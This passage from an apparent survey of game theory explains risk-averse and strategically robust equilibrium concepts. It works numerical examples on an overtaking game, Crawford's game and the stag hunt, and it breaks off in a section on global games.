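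Mavronicolas and Monien's theorem does not quite cover their main example, expectation minus variance. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (2015) shows that this valuation is not strictly convex in the required sense. In the counterexample, one action pays 4.5 or 3.5, each with probability ¼, and otherwise 0. The other pays 5 with probability 1/10, 3.75 with probability 2/5, and otherwise 0. Both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4.125, so mixing them does not lower the player's valuation.

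Brautbar, Kearns and Syed (2010) filled this gap for two-player games in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*. They studied a class of objectives that includes expectation minus any positive multiple of the variance or standard deviation, and proved that if every payoff is drawn at random, then with probability 1 neither player mixes in any equilibrium. As in Crawford's game, the opponent's probabilities would have to equalise both the averages and the variances of all the actions a player mixes, and there are too few probabilities to do both. *Matching pennies* is an exception because each player's payoff already has the largest possible variance, so a coin toss cannot add to it.

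Pure equilibria are unaffected. If players subtract variance, the overtaking game keeps both of its pure equilibria no matter how cautious the drivers are, because neither driver faces any uncertainty there. But it loses its mixed equilibrium, the only one in which the drivers were a risk to each other. For a theory of strategic risk, losing that equilibrium may be a worse failure than having no equilibrium at all.

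A similar restriction appears when payoffs have several components, such as time and money. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) considers players who apply a utility function to their average result on each component. If that function is strictly quasi-convex, a player will mix only actions that give the same average on every component.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

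If only some games have an equilibrium, anyone using the theory has to find out whether theirs does. Fiat and Papadimitriou stated that this problem is NP-complete for two-player games in which the players maximise expectation minus variance. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that solves such a problem quickly in every case. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would lead to quick methods for all of them.

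Their argument turned logical formulas into games. If there is a way of making the formula true, the players can settle on it. Otherwise they end up in a copy of Crawford's game, which has no equilibrium. Mavronicolas and Monien reported that the proof contained gaps and errors, which Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged by email in 2015, saying they believed it could be repaired. Mavronicolas and Monien supplied a different proof, again with a version of Crawford's game inside it. It establishes that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems even when all the numbers in the game are small. They proved the same for games with many players who have two strategies each. (Their players minimise costs, so in their paper "expectation plus variance" describes a cautious player. For players who maximise payoffs it describes a gambler.)

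*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), a thesis on games played over a network of positions, still treats the existence of a risk-sensitive equilibrium that meets given constraints as a computational problem.

### Which preferences are safe

Fiat and Papadimitriou compared six ways of valuing a gamble.

| What the player maximises | Does every finite game have an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
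| expectation | yes |
| expectation plus variance | yes |
| the probability of getting more than a fixed amount | yes |
| expectation minus variance | no |
| the amount the player gets with at least 95% probability | no |
| the midpoint between the best and worst possible payoffs | no |

Players who maximise expectation plus variance still have an equilibrium, because variance is concave in a player's own probabilities. A player who likes variance is willing to randomise, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Other players might maximise the chance of passing a threshold, such as a patient who needs a fixed sum for an operation. This is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a utility of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so an equilibrium exists here too.

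Risk-averse players can have equilibria too. The driver with a square-root utility of money is risk-averse in the ordinary sense, but has an expected utility that is linear in the probabilities. If both drivers in the overtaking game start with $50 and have this utility, they have a mixed equilibrium in which each overtakes about 12% of the time, compared with 23% for risk-neutral drivers. Stating their values as certainty equivalents doesn't change the equilibrium, because the ranking of strategies stays the same. When Fiat and Papadimitriou write that "risk averse" players lose their equilibria, they mean players who dislike variance in a way that no utility function can express.

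### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's own solution drops Nash equilibrium's requirement that a player using a mixed strategy be as uncertain about their own action as everyone else is. Crawford thought it odd to require this of people who may know what they are going to do. In an *equilibrium in beliefs*, each player's belief about another is a probability distribution over that other player's best responses, and the players themselves need not randomise.

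In the game with r = ½, B believes that A plays up with probability 0.242, and A believes that B plays left with probability 0.457. These are the values at which the best responses jumped. With these beliefs, up and down are equally good for A, and left and right are equally good for B, so each player expects only actions that the other has reason to take. Crawford proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium if preferences are continuous. If preferences are also quasi-concave, it is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The old objection that businesspeople don't toss coins doesn't apply here, because the probabilities describe what other players expect, which is one of the readings of mixed strategies given earlier.

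The drawback is that the theory no longer predicts what anyone will do. A may play either up or down, and nothing in the players' behavior makes their beliefs accurate. If A plays up every time, B's estimate of 24% is badly wrong, and after a few rounds B would notice and play right. The beliefs can be accurate if A is drawn from a large population in which 24% play up, but something outside the model has to keep the share at 24%.

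Players can also avoid randomizing their own actions if a third party does it for them. In a correlated equilibrium, the third party draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player gains by disobeying. Brautbar and colleagues proved that a correlated equilibrium always exists if the objectives are continuous and convex, and showed that Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs is a special case.

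Their example is *Chicken*, in which two drivers head towards each other and can swerve or dare. If both swerve they get 6 each, if both dare they get 0, and otherwise the one who dares gets 7 and the other 2. Risk-neutral drivers dare a third of the time in the mixed equilibrium. If the drivers penalise variance at about 0.04 per unit, they will obey a third party that independently instructs each of them to dare a quarter of the time. Both then dare in one encounter out of 16. If the third party instead tells both to swerve in 60% of encounters and picks one driver to dare in the rest, the drivers still obey, there are no crashes, and the average payoff rises from 5.06 to 5.4. But this needs a mediator whom both drivers trust, which two strangers don't have.

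The distinction between a player's mixture and other people's beliefs about it also matters outside mean-variance models. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (2020) uses a psychological model in which people distort probabilities. Some of its games have no equilibrium if others know exactly how a player randomises, but an equilibrium always exists if they can also be unsure about how the player randomises. The distinction matters for the opposite reason in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), where players do not know the odds, guard against the worst ones, and so may actively prefer to randomise.

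### Whose variance counts

More recent work keeps real mixed strategies and changes what counts as risk. The law of total variance shows how. Let A take action a with probability pₐ. Write mₐ for the average payoff of that action and vₐ for its variance, both calculated over what the others might do. The total variance of A's payoff is then

Σ pₐvₐ + [ Σ pₐmₐ² − (Σ pₐmₐ)² ].

The sum in front comes from the other players. The term in square brackets comes from A's own randomising, and it is zero if A uses a pure strategy or if all the actions in the mixture have the same average.

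Suppose a driver tosses a fair coin to decide whether to overtake, and the oncoming driver pulls out 1% of the time. The variance of the first driver's payoff is 75.9. The oncoming driver's behavior contributes 24.4 of this, and the coin contributes 51.5 because it determines whether the first driver's expected payoff is about 5 or about 19.

Now subtract γ times the total variance from the average payoff, where γ is a positive number that measures how much the player dislikes variance. The result is

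Σ pₐ(mₐ − γvₐ) − γ[ Σ pₐmₐ² − (Σ pₐmₐ)² ].

Every term here is linear in A's probabilities except the last square. The two minus signs in front of it cancel, so the square is added, which makes the objective convex. This term produced the jump in Crawford's game. If A ignores the part of the variance that comes from A's own randomising, the square disappears. The objective is then linear, and therefore concave, so Nash's theorem applies unchanged.

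In Crawford's game with r = ½ and γ = 1, the mixed equilibrium that this restores has A playing up with probability 0.242 and B playing left with probability 0.457. These probabilities are the same as in the equilibrium in beliefs, but the players now actually randomise. Brautbar and colleagues used the same linear objective as a step in their existence proof.

Slumbers and colleagues leave out the player's own randomness in a slightly different way. They first average A's payoff over A's own mixture, separately for each action b that B might take, and then measure how much that average varies with b. The variance they subtract is

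Σ_b q_b ( Σₐ pₐu(a, b) − M )²,

where q_b is the probability of b, u(a, b) is A's payoff and M is the overall average. This is a sum of squares in A's probabilities, so it is convex, and subtracting it leaves a concave objective. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium in every finite game. Slumbers and colleagues contrast this with Fiat and Papadimitriou's negative result for a similar-looking objective. The results don't conflict, because the two objectives count different variances.

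*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) explicitly assumes that players are not averse to their own randomness. For a broad family of risk measures, it defines "action-dependent" risk aversion, which measures risk separately for each action, and "aggregate" risk aversion, which first averages over the player's own mixture. It proves that an equilibrium always exists under either definition. The equilibrium concepts in the next section rest on this step.

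### Is it justified to ignore one's own randomness?

Mazumdar and colleagues give two reasons for the assumption. The first is that an equilibrium may not exist without it, which makes the assumption mathematically useful but is not evidence that players behave that way. The second is that research on risk-sensitive control already treats only the environment as a source of risk. This precedent is reasonable but perhaps not a strong test of the assumption, because a controller facing a fixed environment can often do without randomising, whereas players in a game like Crawford's cannot.

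The timing of the coin toss provides a better argument. A player who looks at the coin before acting knows which action is coming, so the only uncertainty left is what the others will do, which is what the action-dependent measure counts. In the overtaking example, the 51.5 that this measure ignores is mostly the difference between arriving late and arriving early. The driver chose to leave that difference to a coin and could have removed it at any time.

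The timing argument does not support the aggregate measure. In Crawford's game with r = ½, suppose A plays up with probability 1/3. A's average payoff is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 if B plays left and 2/3 × ½ = 1/3 if B plays right. Since the average does not depend on B, A's risk is zero under the aggregate measure. But A actually receives 1, ½ or 0, and if B also plays left with probability 1/3, the standard deviation of A's payoff is 1/3, equal to its average. This pair of strategies is the ordinary risk-neutral equilibrium, and it is also the equilibrium under the aggregate measure for every value of γ, however much the players dislike variance.

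The players would also want to disobey their own coin tosses. If A's coin selects "up", playing up has an average payoff of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9. Playing down has the same average and a quarter of the variance, so a cautious A would rather play down. The equilibrium holds only if A is bound to obey the coin. A computer program can be built to do so, but a person may not be bound in this way.

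Averaging first is right in some settings. An investor who puts a third of a sum into one asset and two thirds into another receives the weighted average of the two returns. Someone who draws a new action many times while the opponent's action stays fixed also gets close to the average. But a driver who meets one oncoming car has no such averaging, and a crash caused by the driver's own coin toss does as much damage as any other.

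The experiments that Crawford reviewed do not settle whether people mind their own randomising. In Coombs and Huang's experiment, 59% of the rankings that violated independence were consistent with a liking for mixtures and 41% with a dislike of them. Three later sets of experiments found a roughly even split.

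## Theory: three equilibrium concepts that count risk from others

Like Nash equilibrium, the three concepts in this section require each player's strategy to be a best response to the others' strategies. However, they replace the expected payoff with a quantity that also falls when the other players' behaviour puts the player at risk. All three exclude the risk from the player's own randomising, so every finite game has an equilibrium of each kind. They differ in how they measure risk and in how hard their equilibria are to find.

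### Mean-variance equilibrium

Slumbers and colleagues call their concept the "risk-averse equilibrium", but the name mean-variance equilibrium describes it better. If s is the player's mixed strategy and t is the other player's, the player maximises

r(s, t) = u(s, t) − γ Var(s, t),

where u is the expected payoff and γ is the weight on variance. This is the same variance as in the previous section, but covariances give a simpler way to calculate it. If c(a, a′) is the covariance of the payoffs of actions a and a′ over everything the other player might do, then

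Var(s, t) = Σ s(a) s(a′) c(a, a′),

summed over all pairs of actions. Investors calculate the variance of a portfolio in the same way, with assets in place of actions.

Suppose again that B overtakes 1% of the time. For A, the variance is 0.25 for staying and 48.5 for overtaking. The covariance between them is 3.5, which is positive because both actions have lower payoffs when B overtakes. Staying scores 4.95 − 0.25γ and overtaking scores 19.3 − 48.5γ, so A prefers to stay once γ exceeds 0.30. Slumbers and colleagues give 0.32 because they round the averages to 5 and 20.

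They also write that staying is optimal above a weight of 0.32, which is true only if the alternative is to overtake every time. At that weight, a driver who overtakes 46% of the time scores 7.7, compared with 4.9 for always staying and 3.8 for always overtaking. The score leaves out the randomness of the driver's own choice, so mixing the two actions lowers the risk, as diversifying a portfolio does. A driver who can mix begins to overtake less often at a weight of about 0.16 and stops overtaking completely only at about 2.2.

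If B never overtakes, the variance is zero, so it misses the risk that B might. Slumbers and colleagues therefore require players to give every action at least a small fixed probability. Unlike the trembles in trembling-hand perfection, these probabilities do not shrink to zero, so a large enough γ can change what the players do.

With the trembles included, finding a best response means solving a quadratic programme, which maximises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints. Because the function is concave, standard software solves it quickly. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy solves that player's programme given the other's strategy. With trembles of 1%, the overtaking game has a symmetric equilibrium and a lopsided one in which B overtakes only by tremble.

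| Weight on variance | How often A overtakes in the lopsided equilibrium | How often each driver overtakes in the symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 4% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |

At a weight of 2 the two equilibria coincide, and both drivers stay in lane apart from their trembles.

Slumbers and colleagues also prove that, for any given strategy of the other player and any average payoff the player wants, some value of γ leads to the strategy that reaches that average with the least variance. However, they acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which γ corresponds to which average.

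Slumbers and colleagues use stochastic fictitious play to find an equilibrium. In each round, every player averages the strategies the other has used so far, solves the quadratic programme against that average, and plays the solution. If the strategies settle, they have reached an equilibrium, but it is less clear when they will. Slumbers and colleagues rely on known convergence results for two-player zero-sum games and for potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from switching. In the version of fictitious play they describe, each player subtracts a penalty that depends only on that player's own strategy, but the variance penalty also depends on the opponent's strategy, so the known results may not apply. Their simulations on randomly generated games are more encouraging.

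### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi replace variance with a convex risk measure in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper. Such a measure has three properties. A gamble that never pays less than another is never riskier. Adding a sure amount to a gamble lowers its risk by that amount. Splitting a stake between two gambles carries no more risk than the weighted average of their separate risks.

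Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied proved in 2002 that every measure of this kind is a worst case with a penalty. Stated as a value to maximise, the measure becomes

V(s, t) = min over p of [ u(s, p) + (1/τ) D(p, t) ].

In effect, the player imagines an adversary who replaces the others' real strategies t with some other behaviour p. The adversary tries to lower the player's payoff but incurs a penalty D for departing from t. A larger τ reduces this penalty, so τ measures the player's caution. As τ approaches zero, the adversary can no longer depart from t, and V becomes the expected payoff.

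The best-known penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(b) log[p(b)/t(b)], summed over the others' actions b. With this penalty the minimum has a simple formula,

V(s, t) = −(1/τ) log Σ t(b) e^(−τu(s, b)),

which is the entropic risk measure written as a value. For a single action it equals the statistic K(a) from the discussion of statistic response equilibria, with a = −τ.

With τ = 0.1 and a 1% chance that B pulls out, overtaking is worth −4.81 to A. The adversary raises the probability that B pulls out from 1% to 92%, which lowers A's expected payoff from 19.3 to −44.2, and incurs a penalty of 39.4. It distorts the probabilities most where a bad action by B would do the most damage, so if A stays in lane, it raises the probability only to 1.6%.

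Of the two actions, A prefers staying once τ exceeds 0.077. The published paper focuses on aggregate risk aversion, which averages over the player's own mixture first. In that version, A again shifts gradually, starting to mix at τ = 0.05 and giving up overtaking at τ = 0.68.

Players in a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) also choose imperfectly. Each maximises V(s, t) − εν(s), where ν grows as the strategy s concentrates on fewer actions, and ε measures imprecision. If ν is the negative entropy Σ s(a) log s(a), a player who scores each action separately makes logit choices, in which an action's probability falls exponentially as its score falls. If ν is the "log barrier" −Σ log s(a), it grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, and mistakes remain more common than with negative entropy.

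Caution is combined with imprecision to make an equilibrium easier to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard even with two players, and Mazumdar and colleagues explain that neither caution nor imprecision alone removes this difficulty in every game. Together they can, and the players can find the resulting equilibrium by no-regret learning. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over many rounds than the player did. Many simple learning rules, such as repeatedly taking a small step towards a higher payoff, make the average regret shrink to zero.

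In an ordinary game, such learning leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy. This equilibrium can require players to coordinate and can include actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

Mazumdar and colleagues turn the imagined adversaries into players, so a two-player game becomes a four-player game in which each real player has their own adversary. Each player and their adversary have opposing objectives, so the payoffs and penalties cancel in the sum of the four objectives, leaving only the terms for imprecision. If those terms are large enough, averaging the play in any coarse correlated equilibrium gives a true equilibrium of the four-player game. The two real players' strategies in that equilibrium form an RQE.

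"Large enough" has an exact meaning. For players with the entropic measure and the log barrier, Mazumdar and colleagues give the condition

ε₁τ₁ × ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1.

The condition doesn't include the payoffs. Since ε is measured in points and τ is per point, their product has no unit, and the same condition applies to every two-player game. More cautious players can be more precise and still satisfy it.

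The condition is demanding for players who are only moderately cautious. In the overtaking game with two identical drivers, the least imprecision that it allows gives these symmetric equilibria:

| Caution τ | Imprecision ε | How often each driver overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

At τ = 0.1, the drivers overtake as often as risk-neutral drivers do in the ordinary mixed equilibrium, because their imprecision cancels the effect of their caution. A computable equilibrium therefore may not be safe. With more than two players, the minimum imprecision required of each player is a sum with one term for every other player, so it grows with the number of players.

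### Strategically robust equilibrium

Instead of charging the adversary a penalty, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, set a limit. The adversary may choose any behaviour within a distance δ of what the others really do. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's strategy s maximises

min { u(s, p) : W(p, t) ≤ δ },

where t is the others' equilibrium behaviour and W is an optimal-transport distance.

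This distance treats probability like a pile of earth. Turning one strategy into another means moving probability from some actions to others, and the cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels. If B can only stay or overtake, and these actions are a distance of 1 apart, then raising B's probability of overtaking from 1% to 11% costs 0.1. If B can also edge out to look, an analyst might put edging out at a distance of 1 from staying and overtaking at a distance of 2. Shifting 10% of the probability from staying to edging out then costs 0.1, and shifting it to overtaking costs 0.2. (This is the simplest version of the distance. Other versions raise the distances to a power.)

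When δ = 0, the adversary can do nothing and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When δ is large enough to allow any behaviour, every player uses a security strategy. In the overtaking game, A prefers to stay once B's probability of overtaking, including the adversary's addition, exceeds 3/13. If B's own probability of overtaking is 1%, this happens at δ = 0.22.

If both drivers use the same δ and it is below 3/13, the game keeps its two pure equilibria, and in the mixed equilibrium each driver overtakes with probability 3/13 − δ. Above 3/13, the only equilibrium is for both drivers to stay in lane. The two original pure equilibria disappear even without trembles because the adversary can use actions that B never takes. Lanzetti and colleagues chose the optimal-transport distance partly for this reason.

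They illustrate the range between Nash equilibrium and security strategies with an autonomous car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In the two pure Nash equilibria, either the car maintains its speed while the family waits, or it stops while the family crosses. The first is disastrous if the family crosses after all. If both sides use security strategies, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. For δ between 0.11 and 0.65, the only strategically robust equilibrium is for the car to decelerate and the family to wait. Most people would probably call this sensible driving, but neither Nash equilibrium nor security strategies produce it.

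Lanzetti and colleagues prove that a strategically robust equilibrium exists under the same conditions as a mixed Nash equilibrium, even in games where players choose from a continuous range, such as prices or quantities. The proof depends on the permitted set of behaviours changing continuously as its centre moves. When a player has several opponents, the set includes coordinated deviations, so the player is also protected if they all deviate at once.

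A player can find a best response by solving an ordinary linear programme, even though the adversary has infinitely many behaviours to choose from. Duality makes this possible by replacing the fixed limit on distance with a penalty per unit of distance. For two players, the equilibrium conditions then form a linear complementarity problem, which software that finds Nash equilibria this way can solve.

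In the worst case, finding this equilibrium is also no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Both problems belong to a class called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast method that finds it every time. Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that robustness may even make the search easier, since security strategies, at the far end of the range, are quick to compute. Unlike Mazumdar and colleagues, they don't guarantee fast computation, but they also don't need to assume that players make mistakes.

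In a two-player zero-sum game, strategically robust equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria for every δ. Each player's opponent is already trying to do as much harm as possible, so adding an imagined adversary doesn't change the equilibria.

### The same driver under each measure

Another common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst share β of a player's results. With β = 5%, overtaking is worth 6 and staying is worth 4, because the worst 5% of overtaking encounters consist of the 1% that end in a crash and another 4% with a payoff of 20. But with β = 4%, overtaking is worth 2.5 and staying 3.75.

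The table shows where A switches from overtaking to staying if B overtakes 1% of the time and A compares only the two pure actions.

| What A uses to rank actions | Caution parameter | A stays when it is |
|---|---|---|
| average minus weighted variance | weight γ | above 0.30 |
| entropic measure | τ | above 0.077 |
| conditional value at risk | share β of worst cases | below 4.3% |
| worst case within a transport distance | distance δ | above 0.22 |

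Conditional value at risk also has an adversary, who can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/β. At β = 4.3%, this adversary can raise B's 1% probability to 3/13, the same probability that the transport adversary reaches at δ = 0.22. Under either measure, A acts like a risk-neutral driver who faces a more dangerous B.

The first two parameters are also related. For small gambles, the entropic value is close to the average minus τ/2 times the variance, so τ = 0.077 should correspond to a variance weight of about 0.04. A driver with that weight would still clearly prefer to overtake, which would score 17.4. The approximation fails here because the crash is a rare, large loss, which the entropic formula weights much more heavily than variance does.

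Setting the four parameters so that the rules agree in one situation doesn't make them agree in another. Suppose a crash becomes ten times as bad, at −500, and a tenth as likely, at 0.1%. Drivers at the switching points in the table would then value overtaking at about −61 under the variance rule, −410 under the entropic measure and −95 under the transport distance, and would all stay. The driver who averages the worst 4.3% of cases would overtake, valuing it at 8 and staying at 4.9, because good results make up most of that 4.3% and outweigh the crash in the average.

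### Faults of the measures

Variance penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a player who subtracts it can prefer a sure 0 to an even chance of 0 or 20. The other three measures never rank that gamble below the sure 0. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to penalise only downward variation.

Like variance, the Kullback-Leibler penalty does not account for actions that the other player never takes. The divergence is infinite if the adversary gives any probability to such an action, so the adversary never does. If B is certain to stay, overtaking is worth 20 at every level of caution. Conditional value at risk also fails to account for such actions, since multiplying a probability of zero by 1/β still gives zero.

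An RQE with this penalty therefore relies on imperfect choice to keep every action possible, and the kind of imperfection matters. Suppose A always overtakes and B's imprecision is ε = 1. With the log barrier, B still overtakes about 2% of the time, which is enough for A's imagined adversary to exploit. With logit choice, B overtakes with probability e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²². An adversary with τ = 0.1 can do almost nothing with so small a probability, so the equilibrium in which A overtakes survives nearly unchanged. Logit choice gives the lowest probability to large mistakes, which are the ones a cautious player needs to guard against.

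This particular penalty causes the fault, and RQE allows others. The reverse Kullback-Leibler penalty, Σ t(b) log[t(b)/p(b)], lets the adversary use actions that B never takes while keeping the penalty finite. If B is certain to stay and τ = 0.1, A then values overtaking at −20.5 and stays in lane. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the same condition, ε₁τ₁ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1, makes the equilibrium computable when players combine this penalty with logit choice. This combination seems better for safety.

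The transport distance avoids both faults, but it requires the modeller to specify how far apart the other player's actions are, which the game's payoffs don't determine. The adversary also uses the whole allowance δ, even when the resulting behaviour is implausible.

Each concept gives the designer a caution parameter that is separate from the payoffs, but the designer still has to choose its value and so decide how much crash risk to accept. For γ and τ, the right value also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If a designer multiplies every reward in the overtaking game by ten, the switching points fall from 0.30 to 0.030 and from 0.077 to 0.0077, and a program that keeps its old setting becomes ten times as cautious. The scale does not affect β and δ.

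### Vague and distorted probabilities

Economists had built caution about other players into equilibrium before any of these concepts appeared. In 1994 James Dow and Sérgio Werlang proposed an equilibrium for players whose beliefs about each other need not add up to 1. The missing part represents a lack of confidence, and an ambiguity-averse player assigns it to the worst outcome. Suppose A's best guess is that B overtakes 1% of the time. A stays in lane if it withholds more than 22% of its belief from that guess. In 2000 Massimo Marinacci developed the idea further in what he called ambiguous games, where the amount of ambiguity is a parameter.

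The result is close to the transport threshold because both approaches move probability towards B's worst action. In Dow and Werlang's equilibrium, doubt about the other player's action is part of a player's belief, while Lanzetti and colleagues leave beliefs out and protect the player against departures from equilibrium play.

Other equilibria use prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains, and exaggerate small probabilities. According to Tversky and Kahneman's average figures from 1992, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 1% chance of a loss has the weight of a 4% chance.

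If A treats the points in the overtaking game as gains and losses from zero, these figures imply that A overtakes when B pulls out 1% of the time but stays once the chance reaches about 5%. A risk-neutral driver would overtake until the chance reached 23%. Some games between players who distort probabilities have no equilibrium.

### Games played over many steps

Driving involves a series of decisions, each affecting the next. A Markov game represents this with a set of states, such as the positions and speeds of the cars. In each state, the players act at the same time and receive payoffs. The game then moves to a new state that depends on their actions and on chance, so players now face both strategic and environmental risk.

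Mazumdar and colleagues extend RQE to games with a fixed number of steps by working backwards. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, and they compute its RQE. They include that equilibrium's value in the payoffs one step earlier, and repeat this until they reach the first step. Each player has separate penalty functions for the other players' behaviour and for the environment, so a designer can make a player neutral to ordinary risk but averse to strategic risk, as Roth's distinction allows.

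Players who don't know the rules of the environment can estimate them from samples, but the number of samples they need grows with the number of combinations of actions. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations in every state.

*Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (Huang, Pham and Haskell, 2019) defines a "risk-aware Markov perfect equilibrium" for games without a final step. At each step, players apply a risk measure, such as conditional value at risk, to the immediate cost plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. This keeps players consistent over time, so a plan that is best at the start remains best later.

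Consistency can make players very pessimistic. For example, a driver who judges each overtaking encounter by the average of its worst 1% of results might value each at −50. Over two separate encounters, the step-by-step value is then −100, the result of crashing twice, which happens once in 10,000 cases. If the driver instead adds up the points from both encounters and averages the worst 1% of totals, the value is −30.7.

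Huang and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to argue that an equilibrium exists in which each player's behaviour depends only on the current state. Their formula applies the risk measure to all randomising, including the player's own, so the problem in Crawford's game returns. Let r = ½ and suppose both players care about the average of their worst 90% of results. When A's two actions are equally good, each is worth 0.30, but a fair coin toss between them is worth only 0.27. A therefore never mixes, the players' best responses cycle as before, and there is no equilibrium, even if they repeat the game forever. The existence result appears to need a further condition, such as excluding the player's own randomising from the risk measure.

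*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies RQE in games with too many states to list. Learning programs must estimate payoffs in such games, and small errors can have large effects on a Nash equilibrium. Suppose B always stays, A gets 5 for staying, and A's estimate of the payoff for overtaking falls from 5.01 to 4.99. A's best response changes from always overtaking to always staying. A risk-neutral player who makes logit choices with ε = 1 would only reduce the probability of overtaking from 50.2% to 49.8%.

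Gonzales and colleagues prove that the strategies in an RQE change smoothly with the estimated payoffs. They also keep the two penalties separate, because only the risk from other players changes when those players change their strategies.

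## Theory: choosing between a safe and a more rewarding equilibrium

In the equilibrium concepts of the previous section, players dislike uncertain payoffs. Strategic risk also matters to players who care only about their average payoff when a game has several equilibria and they don't know which one the others expect. The usual example is the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

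| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter wants to do the same as the other, unlike the drivers in the overtaking game, who each want to do the opposite. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p, while hunting hare always gives 3. A therefore hunts stag only if p is at least 3/4. At p = 0.7, stag averages 2.8, so a risk-neutral hunter chooses hare, even though both hunters know they would do better hunting stag together.

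Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate the problem with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. If you both accept, that is an equilibrium and the best result for both of you. But the bet is worth taking only if you are at least 90% sure the stranger will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

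### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two considerations in their 1988 book on choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. Hunting stag payoff-dominates hunting hare because each player gets 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance compares what the players would lose by leaving. Let L_A(s) be the amount A loses by being the only one to abandon equilibrium s, and L_B(s) the same for B. Then s risk-dominates t if

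L_A(s) × L_B(s) > L_A(t) × L_B(t).

A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, so the product of the two hunters' losses is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. Hunting hare risk-dominates hunting stag because its product is larger.

The same ranking follows from the beliefs that players need, which makes the product less arbitrary than it looks. To hunt stag, each hunter has to be at least 75% sure that the other will hunt stag. To hunt hare, each has to be only 25% sure that the other will hunt hare. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one for which the two players' required beliefs add up to less than 1. They add up to 0.5 for hare and 1.5 for stag, so hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, a simpler test is to compare the average payoffs against a partner who is equally likely to do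 either, which are 2 for stag and 3 for hare.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from four conditions, which van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out for games with two players and two actions:

- Either one equilibrium dominates the other or they tie.
- They tie if the game is symmetric and the players have opposite favourites.
- The ranking depends only on the players' best responses.
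- Raising a player's payoff in an equilibrium never counts against it.

The overtaking game is a tie of this kind. In either pure equilibrium, one driver would lose 15 by deviating and the other would lose 50. The product of these losses is 750 in both equilibria, so risk dominance does not determine who should overtake.

The condition about best responses separates risk dominance from payoff dominance. Suppose someone pays each hunter 2 whenever the other hunts hare. Hunting hare together now gives 5 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 2. Each hunter's payment depends only on the other's choice, so the required belief is still 3/4 and the products are still 1 and 9. But hare now payoff-dominates stag, even though neither hunter's incentives have changed.

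### Why trembles leave both equilibria standing

Trembling-hand perfection, which Selten proposed in 1975, does not help choose between the two equilibria because both survive very small trembles. Hunting stag remains a best response as long as the partner mistakenly hunts hare no more than 25% of the time, and hunting hare remains one as long as the partner mistakenly hunts stag no more than 75% of the time.

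The test does remove some equilibria. If hares were worth nothing, both hunting hare would still be an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would also get nothing. But it would fail the test, because any chance that the partner hunts stag by mistake would make stag the better choice. The original stag hunt has no such tie between hare and stag at either equilibrium. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a hunter who switches alone is worse off, and strict equilibria pass every established test of this type. To choose between them, a theory has to explain where the hunters' beliefs come from.

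### Hunters who are slightly unsure of the payoffs

One explanation models the hunt as a global game, in which chance draws the payoffs from a range and each player observes them with a small error. Suppose the value of a hare, x, depends on how many hares are in the forest, and every value in a wide range is equally likely beforehand. Each hunter looks around and estimates x with an independent error of at most 0.1.

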